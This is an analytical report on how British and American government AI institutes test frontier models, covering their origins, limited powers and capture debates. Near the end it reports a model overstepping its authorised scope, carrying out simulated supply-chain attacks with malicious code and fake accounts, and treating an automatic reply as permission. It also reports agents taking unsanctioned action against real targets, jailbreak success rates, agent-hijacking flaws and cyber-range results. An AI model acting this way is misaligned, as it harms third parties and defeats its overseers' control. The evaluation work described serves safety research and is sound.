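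These provisions were compulsory, but they required companies only to report test results, not to run every test on the list. They did not give government testers access to the models or let officials stop a release. The order gave the government information about company testing, but most of the testing still happened outside government.

Government testing developed through the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration launched around the time of the Bletchley summit, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed that their institutes would work together on testing, standards and research. In August the US institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

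President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had lasted less than 15 months. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that he considered the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation.

The 2024 agreements outlasted the order that had made reports compulsory. A government spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were still running under updated terms. A new president could cancel the order with a signature, but the voluntary agreements could continue as long as the government agency and the two companies wanted them.

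### New names and narrower aims

Both institutes dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and shifted the institute's focus from bias and misinformation to threats such as cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site that contains errors elsewhere. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including child exploitation, according to the same site.

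If that account is right, the institute gave up part of its original remit. The evaluations it planned in 2023 included biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm and effects on democracy, and its early experiment on career advice for teenagers came from that part of the programme. Cyberattacks and biological weapons were also in the plans from the start, so the renaming narrowed the existing agenda more than it created a new one.

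The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. It kept testing models, although observers had expected it to concentrate on speeding up AI development, Axios reports. Its published evaluations include one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The subjects of American testing also narrowed. The July 2023 commitments had included "societal risks" alongside national security, and companies had promised research on bias, discrimination and privacy. CAISI's announcement of its May 2026 agreements mentions national security and the state of international competition in AI, but not bias or discrimination. This suited a government that did not want to hold back the industry, since officials could treat cyberattacks and weapons as security problems without taking on broader questions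 about AI's social effects.

CAISI also did some work outside its agreements with developers. In March 2026 it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, and it partnered with the agency that buys goods and services for the federal government (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). OpenMined had also been one of the British taskforce's 11 partners. The same small group of technical organisations was still supplying methods to both governments more than two years later.

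Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job of director at the American agency, CAISI, after four days. Chris Fall was in charge when CAISI announced its new agreements on 5 May 2026.

### What changed by May 2026

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers covered to five. CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations, but NIST did not specify how many took place before release, so the total does not establish how often CAISI tested a model early enough to influence its release.

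Like company testing, testing under the agreements examined the model, but the testers received different versions. ARC had tested early versions of GPT-4 and could not train them further. CAISI's testers frequently received models with reduced or removed safeguards.

In 2024 the British institute wrote that many of AI's risks would come from "the deployment of the model in a given context", and announced a programme to help society withstand those risks. The programme supplemented model testing.

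Release became somewhat less important as a deadline for testing. The Bletchley statement called for tests before and after deployment, and CAISI's agreements allowed both. But the agreements did not link either kind of test to a government decision about whether the model should be on the market.

The 2026 agreements supported testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government could take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies, gave regular feedback on national security questions. People with security clearances could compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons or computer vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's outside experts or a nonprofit could not ordinarily have used.

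Government testing had begun partly because outsiders could not verify what companies reported about their own models, but secrecy often kept outsiders from verifying the government's tests as well. The British institute already kept the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not tailor models to its tests, and it planned to publish only some of its results.

Government agencies still depended on developers for access to models, though they had obtained it from more companies and, in some cases, to more revealing versions. Executive Order 14110 had briefly required companies to supply information, but neither country had given its institute a general right to demand a model.

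Developers also still decided whether to release their models. NIST described the 2026 agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI could tell a company about a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, but the company would decide whether to fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway.

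## Why did testing suit agencies that had no legal powers?

The British and American institutes could not demand documents, set conditions on a model's release or fine a developer. But they could hire experts, sign agreements with companies and publish results, and testing requires little else. Testing may have become the default simply because it fitted what these agencies could do.

Two other explanations are possible. The choice of testing may reflect the influence of AI companies, which had supplied many of the experts and ideas and which testing left in charge of their own releases. Or officials may have worried most about catastrophic abilities and seen testing as the only way to detect them.

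### Testing by consent

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that by the spring of 2024 most governments had chosen not to write binding rules for advanced AI, with the EU and China as notable exceptions. Britain and several other countries set up institutes instead, and model evaluation became their dominant approach within about six months of the Bletchley summit.

An institute could start testing quickly because it did not need a new law. It needed a company's consent, computing power and people who knew how to run the tests. It could also produce results within weeks. The voluntary previews under Executive Order 14409, for example, last up to 30 days.

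Agencies' lack of legal powers may even have made companies more cooperative. The EU's AI Office can legally demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and bring in independent experts. But AI companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI names no companies on this point, so the evidence is thin, but the reasoning is plausible. A company that shows a regulator a weakness may be giving it evidence for a later penalty, and it risks less with an agency that can only advise. The UK government also hoped its institute could be a trusted go-between for AI companies, since competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what rival firms can tell each other.

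Testing also avoided disputes with existing regulators. In the institute's founding document, ministers promised to avoid duplicating other bodies' work and to support the approach already set out in a white paper on AI regulation. Reviewing a chatbot used in hospitals would have required the institute to settle with health regulators who was responsible, a question that did not arise when it tested models before hospitals had them.

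In the United States, testing suited NIST, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. Evaluating a model resembles NIST's other work because staff must decide what to measure, find a reliable method and report the result. A company can accept the measurement without accepting NIST's authority over its product.

The agencies' lack of legal powers can't fully explain why testing came first, because other kinds of oversight can also work by consent. Companies can report incidents voluntarily, and researchers can study public evidence of how people use AI. Britain considered both in 2023 but gave testing priority.

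### How an industry can shape officials' views

Political scientists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. Under the strict definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), the industry must *intentionally* and repeatedly move regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

Carpenter and Moss discuss a famous 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. The courts had limited the commission's functions, and Olney thought it satisfied the public's demand for supervision even though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". A critic could say much the same about an AI institute that tests models but cannot stop their release. But Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter only shows what one lawyer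 with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do.

Officials can also come to share an industry's view of a problem without being bribed or pressured, which is known as cognitive capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) uses the broader term "cultural capture" and describes three ways it can happen. Officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks.

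Some of Kwak's evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers gave some participants a star, supposedly for doing well in a quiz but effectively at random, and other players then offered those participants more money. He also tells of a bank executive who, in 2010, introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the new consumer protection agency. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the existing bank regulator.

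Kwak expects these influences to matter most when an issue is complex and an agency has little capacity to study it. Both were true of the British government in 2023, when the responsible department had a single frontier AI researcher. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that AI policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to people with expertise, and that the dominant technology companies supplying it have interests of their own. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, notes that secondments can build officials' expertise but also raise concerns about people moving between government and industry.

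Applied to the institutes, the argument is that officials learned about AI risk from people who had worked at or with AI companies and who thought in terms of dangerous capabilities, evaluations and thresholds. Officials who adopted these ideas might focus on what a model could do in a test, and ask less often who would use it or who should decide on its release.

The UK government also called the companies partners. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed Google DeepMind as a partner alongside the United States and Singapore. Kwak quotes Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, on how regulators can slip into "problem solving with the institution" instead of enforcing rules. The AI institutes had no rules to enforce, so most of what they could do was solve problems with companies.

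### What policy experts said about company influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) is the most detailed study of this influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, after Britain had opened its institute but before the American institute signed its first agreements with developers. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups or a foundation, four of them European or British. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

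Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The experts most often chose these:

| Form of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
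| Status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

An expert at a British think tank said companies held workshops that shaped which AI risks policymakers considered important. A think tank executive thought that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the companies' White House commitments had "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Both the policy and the commitments made testing central. Wei and colleagues added that such agenda-setting is not always harmful.

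A former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue over technical details, where they knew more than their critics. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. The British expert worried that technical discussion could turn a political question, in which many groups had a stake, into a matter for specialists. Model testing carries this risk because few people outside the field can dispute a result or suggest a better test.

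Companies managed information mostly by withholding it. Interviewees mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4 and that companies revealed little about their training data. Government testing could counter this influence because an agency that runs its own tests depends less on the developer's account, though it still needs the developer's model. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and suggest that fully funding NIST would help.

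The interviews are evidence of what informed outsiders believed, but they don't measure how much companies changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewers asked about companies' harmful influence but not their beneficial influence. The study covered American policy in general and did not examine why governments had chosen pre-deployment testing.

### Replies to the capture argument

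Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. None suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes for finance, and none thought companies were then trying to capture policy through the structure of AI governance, which would include the design of agencies. These answers count against the cognitive-capture argument, although officials and policy experts who had adopted the industry's assumptions might not notice that they had.

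The institutes' recruits also differed from the bank regulators Kwak describes. Many had worked on AI safety because they thought the technology might be dangerous. Kwak contrasts financial regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already want to protect the environment and which observers often cite as an agency that industry has not captured. The AI institutes may be closer to the EPA. According to Wei and colleagues, executives who opposed regulation liked to cite engineers who were not worried about AI, but the British government mostly hired people who were worried.

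Advocacy groups can shape officials' ideas too. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, calls such groups "Baptists", after the churchgoers whose support for bans on alcohol also helped bootleggers. It argues that they can make some ways of framing a problem seem legitimate and push others aside, especially when a technology is new. The nonprofits that studied dangerous capabilities may have had this effect on the institutes. But their influence is hard to separate from the companies', because many people worked for both nonprofits and companies.

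Companies also differed in what they wanted. Some asked for binding rules, and Wei's interviewees disagreed about why. One thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. Another thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that competitors had to meet the same standard while they themselves avoided new costs. Trade associations generally lobbied against regulation, and many companies that supported it publicly were much less supportive in private.

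Some companies also wanted governments to regulate particular *uses* of AI instead of general-purpose models. These companies could oppose binding rules on models and still accept voluntary tests of them, which were much less of a burden. If the institutes had followed the companies' preference for regulating uses, they might have concentrated on reviewing AI in hospitals, banks and schools.

Companies' resistance to giving access is also hard to interpret. Days before the Bletchley summit, the British government was still trying to secure the access that companies had promised in June. They might have moved faster if testing had been their own idea. But a company might prefer no testing to voluntary testing, and voluntary testing to a law. It would then both delay access and support the institute as an alternative to a law.

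Governments also influence companies. RUSI warns that without shared standards for access, each company has to negotiate alone, and a government can use its contracts and other powers to shape what the company offers. Giving the agencies legal powers would not remove the risk of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would be exposed to pressure from AI companies and from established groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, the media and the healthcare industry.

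### Officials' fear of surprise

Kwak concedes that the bank regulators may have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. British officials may likewise have chosen testing because they thought it was right. In the founding document, ministers gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and the technology secretary called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". They argued that governments had to understand AI better before they could regulate it effectively.

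Looking back on its first year, the AI Safety Institute described its purpose in similar terms, writing that it focused on "the gravest of risks". It had built tests to find out whether the most powerful models were dangerous, and planned to keep updating its findings as models improved. In February 2024, the technology trade association techUK (2024) summarised the tests as early warnings of potential harm and an extra layer of oversight.

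This reasoning is strong for some risks. A government cannot learn from incident reports whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon if nobody has tried yet. The government also could not verify companies' own tests.

The argument is weaker for bias, psychological harm and misinformation, which were also in the institute's early plans. People were already using AI products, so the government could have learned about these harms from users. Ministers also warned that evaluations might not find the full extent of a model's abilities and could not ensure safe development on their own.

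Even if officials thought the danger was serious, their position in 2023 was that they had to understand it before seeking the power to stop a release. That was reasonable for a new institute, but it becomes less convincing with time. In July 2026, the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) still described the institute's role as research, model evaluation and international coordination.

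### Comparing the explanations with the record

The three explanations overlap, but each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional fit | Agencies without powers choose work that companies will consent to; agencies with powers do more | Agencies neglect other voluntary work that would have been equally easy |
| Company influence | Companies steer governments away from binding rules, and officials come to see testing as sufficient | Officials press for powers that companies oppose |
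| Fear of catastrophic abilities | Testers concentrate on the gravest risks, whether or not developers cooperate | Testers spend most of their effort on everyday harms |

All three are consistent with the fact that developers kept control over release, so that fact alone does not help to choose between them.

The agencies' lack of legal powers explains well why testing was voluntary. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic outlasted Executive Order 14110 because they did not depend on it. But the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers, can evaluate models as well as demand documents, so governments evidently value evaluation even when they have other options. The lack of legal powers also cannot explain why Britain put less emphasis on voluntary incident reporting than on testing, unless reporting was harder to organise or officials thought it less useful.

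Fear of catastrophic abilities helps to fill that gap. It explains why both governments were interested in weapons and cyberattacks from the start, and why CAISI evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with which it had no agreement. The early British work on bias fits this explanation less well. Both institutes fit it better after they narrowed their aims in 2025, but by then both countries had new governments with their own reasons for emphasising security.

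Carpenter and Moss offer a demanding three-part test for company influence. A critic must define the public interest in a way that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's deliberate actions were enough to cause a good part of the move.

To show that policy shifted away from the public interest, a critic would first have to define the public interest, which is hard. Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Showing the shift is harder still, because government scrutiny of AI companies increased in 2023. Britain, for example, turned a programme for adopting AI into one for testing it. The critic would have to argue that governments would otherwise have passed binding rules, and that the public would have been better off with them.

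Companies did lobby against such rules. Wei and colleagues describe lobbying in Washington and efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act. This could help explain why the British and American agencies had no legal powers, which the institutional explanation does not explain. But while the lobbying is well documented, companies' role in persuading officials to adopt testing instead is not.

The lack of change since 2023 does not prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss criticise researchers who assume that industry must be protecting a stable policy, when inertia, the difficulty of passing laws or public support could also keep it in place. If company influence did weaken the regime, this might be what they call weak capture, in which the public still benefits from oversight, but less than it could have.

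These explanations could all be partly true. Officials worried about dangerous models, hired people who knew how to test them, and could begin without a new law. Companies cooperated at least partly because they kept control of their releases. There is more direct evidence that governments chose testing because it suited their agencies and because they feared being surprised by a dangerous model than because companies influenced the choice. But much of that evidence comes from governments' own accounts of their reasons.

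Better evidence would include minutes of the founding decisions, advice to ministers on alternatives to testing, and correspondence with companies. The British founding document sets out the institute's functions but does not compare testing with licensing or other forms of oversight. The case for capture would be much stronger if an early draft included legal powers that were removed after companies objected. Evidence that advisers recommended testing before companies had expressed a view would weaken it.

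Even these records might not settle whether officials were cognitively captured. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a blog post about his chapter, Kwak wrote that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from officials acting on their own worldviews. He later conceded, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. Minutes would show which arguments officials accepted, but probably not how they came to find them convincing.

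## What happens in a government test, and what can the results show?

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, after British and American government staff had tested it. In November, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, which later became CAISI) and UK AISI published a technical report on their methods, scores and doubts (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In December, they published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Together, the two reports cover a government test from the day staff get the model to the publication of results.

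### Access and the version tested

Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes access voluntarily. The British and American teams ran separate tests, compared methods, and shared their initial findings with each developer before release. They had each model for only a limited period, and they warned that users, who would have much longer, would probably find ways to get more out of both models and to get past Sonnet's safeguards more thoroughly.

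Testers may also receive an unfinished model. US AISI and UK AISI tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, and that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. Staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They then ran all the tests, fixed the new problems they found, and ran everything again. The institutes made no claims about how any other version of o1 would perform.

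### Choosing what to test

The Sonnet test covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 test covered all of these except safeguards. The institutes included AI development partly because a model that is poor at cyberattacks might still help someone build a model that is good at them.

In its Sonnet test, UK AISI left out three of the nine kinds of skill it had listed as important in cyberattacks: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), malicious code, and knowledge of critical infrastructure. It also rated the difficulty of its tasks, from level 1 for a technically skilled person with no security background to level 6 for a well-resourced nation state. Most tasks were at levels 1 and 2, and none was above level 4, so the test could reveal little about how much Sonnet might help a government's hackers.

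For biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as interpreting DNA sequences. The questions did not test knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI withheld its biology findings, so even this detailed report is an incomplete public record of the test.

### Drawing out what a model can do

For many tasks, staff turned the model into an agent. Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with its next action, which the software carried out inside an isolated virtual computer. This cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of turns. Before the main tests, staff ran the agent on practice tasks, read the transcripts and fixed whatever had limited its performance.

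This work can change the results substantially. Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had a set of programming tools, but much worse without them. US AISI also tested o1 on 33 questions about cloning DNA, asking each one 20 times and scoring the most frequent answer. Scored this way, o1 matched the experts, though its individual answers were less accurate than theirs.

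Scores also depend on the format of the questions. When US AISI rewrote some multiple-choice questions so that the models had to supply the answers themselves, scores generally fell. The multiple-choice format may have overstated what o1 knew by letting it rule out bad options. Strict marking of the rewritten questions may have understated it, because many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379.

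UK AISI staff also helped Sonnet with some tasks it had failed alone. In one, the model found every device on a network and made a correct plan, but could not carry it out even with a person's help. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded this as a failure, although the plan might have helped someone with the skill the model lacked.

UK AISI tried only one agent design in its cyber tests of each model, and said it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Both institutes spent far less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person to do it, so some low scores may reflect limited efforts to draw out the models' abilities.

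### Scoring and comparison

Most of the cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. A computer can mark these. US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, and gave each model ten attempts at each challenge.

The institutes reported two main scores. Pass@1 is the average success rate across single attempts. Pass@10 is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Pass@10 is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can check the result and try again, but less so if the first failed attempt would set off an alarm.

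The table compares each new model with the best of the existing models that the institutes tested alongside it.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges, Pass@10 (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at technical non-expert level, Pass@10 (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
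| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The gap between Sonnet and its predecessor on the UK's harder cyber tasks, which require the skills of someone with one to three years' experience, is also small. Sonnet completed five of the 14 tasks (36%) and its predecessor completed four (29%). A month later, Sonnet scored 46% on a set of 13 tasks at the same level. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI reported a score of 46% in their summary and 36% in their detailed results.

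The o1 result on Cybench is stronger. The model solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three more. But all three were in cryptography, so o1 might not have the same lead on other challenges. The standard error was eight percentage points, which gives a rough 95% range of 29% to 61% for new challenges of the same kind. This range does not account for the possible effect of a different agent design on the score.

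Comparisons with people are also approximate. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each challenge in competition. No model in either report solved a challenge that took the fastest team more than 75 minutes. This gives some idea of the models' limits in 2024, but competition times are a poor guide to how long the work would take in an ordinary job.

Another problem with public challenges is that a model may have seen the answers in training. UK AISI also used private tasks and found slightly lower scores on them, but it had too few tasks to tell whether earlier exposure to the public ones was the reason.

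Both reports carry the same warning that nobody should read the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate for release.

### Testing the safeguards

Jailbreaks are prompts or other tricks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. US AISI tried variants of public jailbreaks on Sonnet and got it to comply with most of the harmful requests in every category tested.

UK AISI tested the new version of Sonnet with an attack it had developed against the previous version. On a public set of harmful requests, the old version had complied 98.7% of the time. The new one complied 77.8% of the time on a single attempt, but when staff tried each request five times, it complied at least once with 97.8% of them. A simple attack on agents raised compliance with a separate set of harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

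A language model judged most of the answers, and staff checked samples of its work. They also checked that their main attack had not made Sonnet less capable. Sonnet's score on difficult science questions was 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it. But the judge marked answers to the harmful requests only on whether Sonnet had complied, not on whether the information was correct.

UK AISI concluded that Sonnet's safeguards would not reliably stop determined people from getting harmful answers. Earlier research had found the same problem in other public models. US AISI and UK AISI did not draw conclusions about Sonnet's overall risk, since developers can also prevent misuse with measures outside the model.

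Safeguards have become harder to beat. UK AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request. By December 2025, they needed several hours for some newer models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Government testing may have contributed to the improvement, but developers were also working on safeguards themselves.

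### Finding and fixing flaws

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) provides clearer evidence that testing helped. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and log in to websites for its user. CAISI staff studied how the system worked and later attacked the released version.

The testers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker, but when they combined the vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the agent, the full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says its work with the two institutes included quickly resolving vulnerabilities like these and joint red-teaming of its safeguards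 against biological misuse.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, but this is a specific example of government staff finding something the company had missed. It is easier to interpret than a capability score because one working attack proves that a flaw exists, and the developer can fix the flaw without first deciding whether the whole product is too risky. However, CAISI found the flaws after release, so the example supports continued testing more than testing before release.

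Developers usually learn the results before the public does. Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings before it released Sonnet in October 2024, but the full report appeared the following month. The delay gives a developer time to fix flaws before attackers hear about them, but customers may start using a model before they can read the government's findings.

### Harder tests in 2026

By April 2026, many of the earlier tests had become too easy for the best models. Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, solved expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

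Each of those tasks tests one skill, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of connected steps. UK AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

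The network was an easier target than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alert. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

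Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete. UK AISI pointed out that a model's abilities can improve noticeably without the release of a new model. A government could therefore publish an accurate test result that is soon out of date.

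The limit on how much a model can do during a test also became more important. In 2024, cutting Sonnet's allowance from 100 messages to 50 barely changed its Cybench score. But Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), and UK AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

UK AISI also estimates how long a task would take a human expert and tracks the longest tasks that models can complete reliably. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of these tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. But only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the institute could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

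It then spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The fastest run, which made headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

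Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. The models had to investigate the systems, test their own ideas, and build or repair tools. But UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several other ways in which the test differed from a real attack:

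- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack.
- An important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well with the simulation.
- The network was small, with no real users, old equipment or cloud services for managing logins.
- A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login details.

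### What can ten attempts show?

The earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded at the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer one is twice as good at the attack.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. This assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every attempt and that one attempt does not affect the next. A model with a true rate of 6.7%, the lower end of the interval, would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65%, the upper end, would succeed three or fewer times only about 2.5% of the time. The same method gives the other intervals in this table.

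| Model and simulation | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The two intervals for Mythos Preview overlap a lot. If the versions were equally good and succeeded in nine of 20 combined attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer version was probably better, since it also solved Cooling Tower, but the results from The Last Ones are weak evidence by themselves.

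The three successes show that the April version could complete the simulated attack, though one would have been enough to show this. They don't show how reliably it could do so, and they are even weaker evidence about other networks, because the interval accounts only for chance variation across repeated attempts at the same simulation. Failures are less informative still, since a model that failed all ten attempts could have a true success rate as high as 31%.

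Counting completed steps helps by distinguishing an attempt that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 3. More attempts would also help, but they cost money and take time. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

### How GPT-6 Astra behaved in a simulation

The Mythos Preview tests measured what the model could do when told to attack a network. In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unauthorised attacks.

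UK AISI reported that in an earlier cyber test, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. For the Astra test, the institute's staff used a simulation with no internet connection. They switched off the classifiers, programs that detect and block cyberattacks. They also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report.

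In some runs, Astra then carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. It wrote malicious code for another organisation's software and invented people to submit it. Other fake accounts posted supportive comments, and a simulated reviewer accepted the code. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

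Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Unclear instructions may therefore explain some of the attacks. But when staff rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

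The 29.2% figure is the rate in one kind of situation, with an important safeguard switched off, so it does not mean that Astra would attack someone in 29.2% of its ordinary work. Help Net Security does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate an interval like those for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI, by contrast, reported that in its own tests Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one of those tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. Both results could be correct, because a model may respect limits in one situation and ignore them in another. But a reader who saw only one of them would think the question was more settled than it was. Socket notes that OpenAI left the independent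 findings out of its launch announcement, although it described them in the system card.

UK AISI thought the main limitation was that Astra might have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and acted differently as a result. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might behave better if it recognises a test, or worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. After the earlier incident on the live internet, researchers were unsure how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

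UK AISI thought Astra might attempt similar attacks outside a simulation. It also said that past incidents were useful for designing tests, but that finding kinds of failure no earlier model had shown was still an urgent, unsolved problem.

### From capability to harm

An attacker using Astra for a real attack would first have to get past OpenAI's safeguards, which combine trained refusals with classifiers and later checks for misuse. The attacker would also need a way into the target's network and would have to avoid or outpace its security staff, UK AISI said in comments quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

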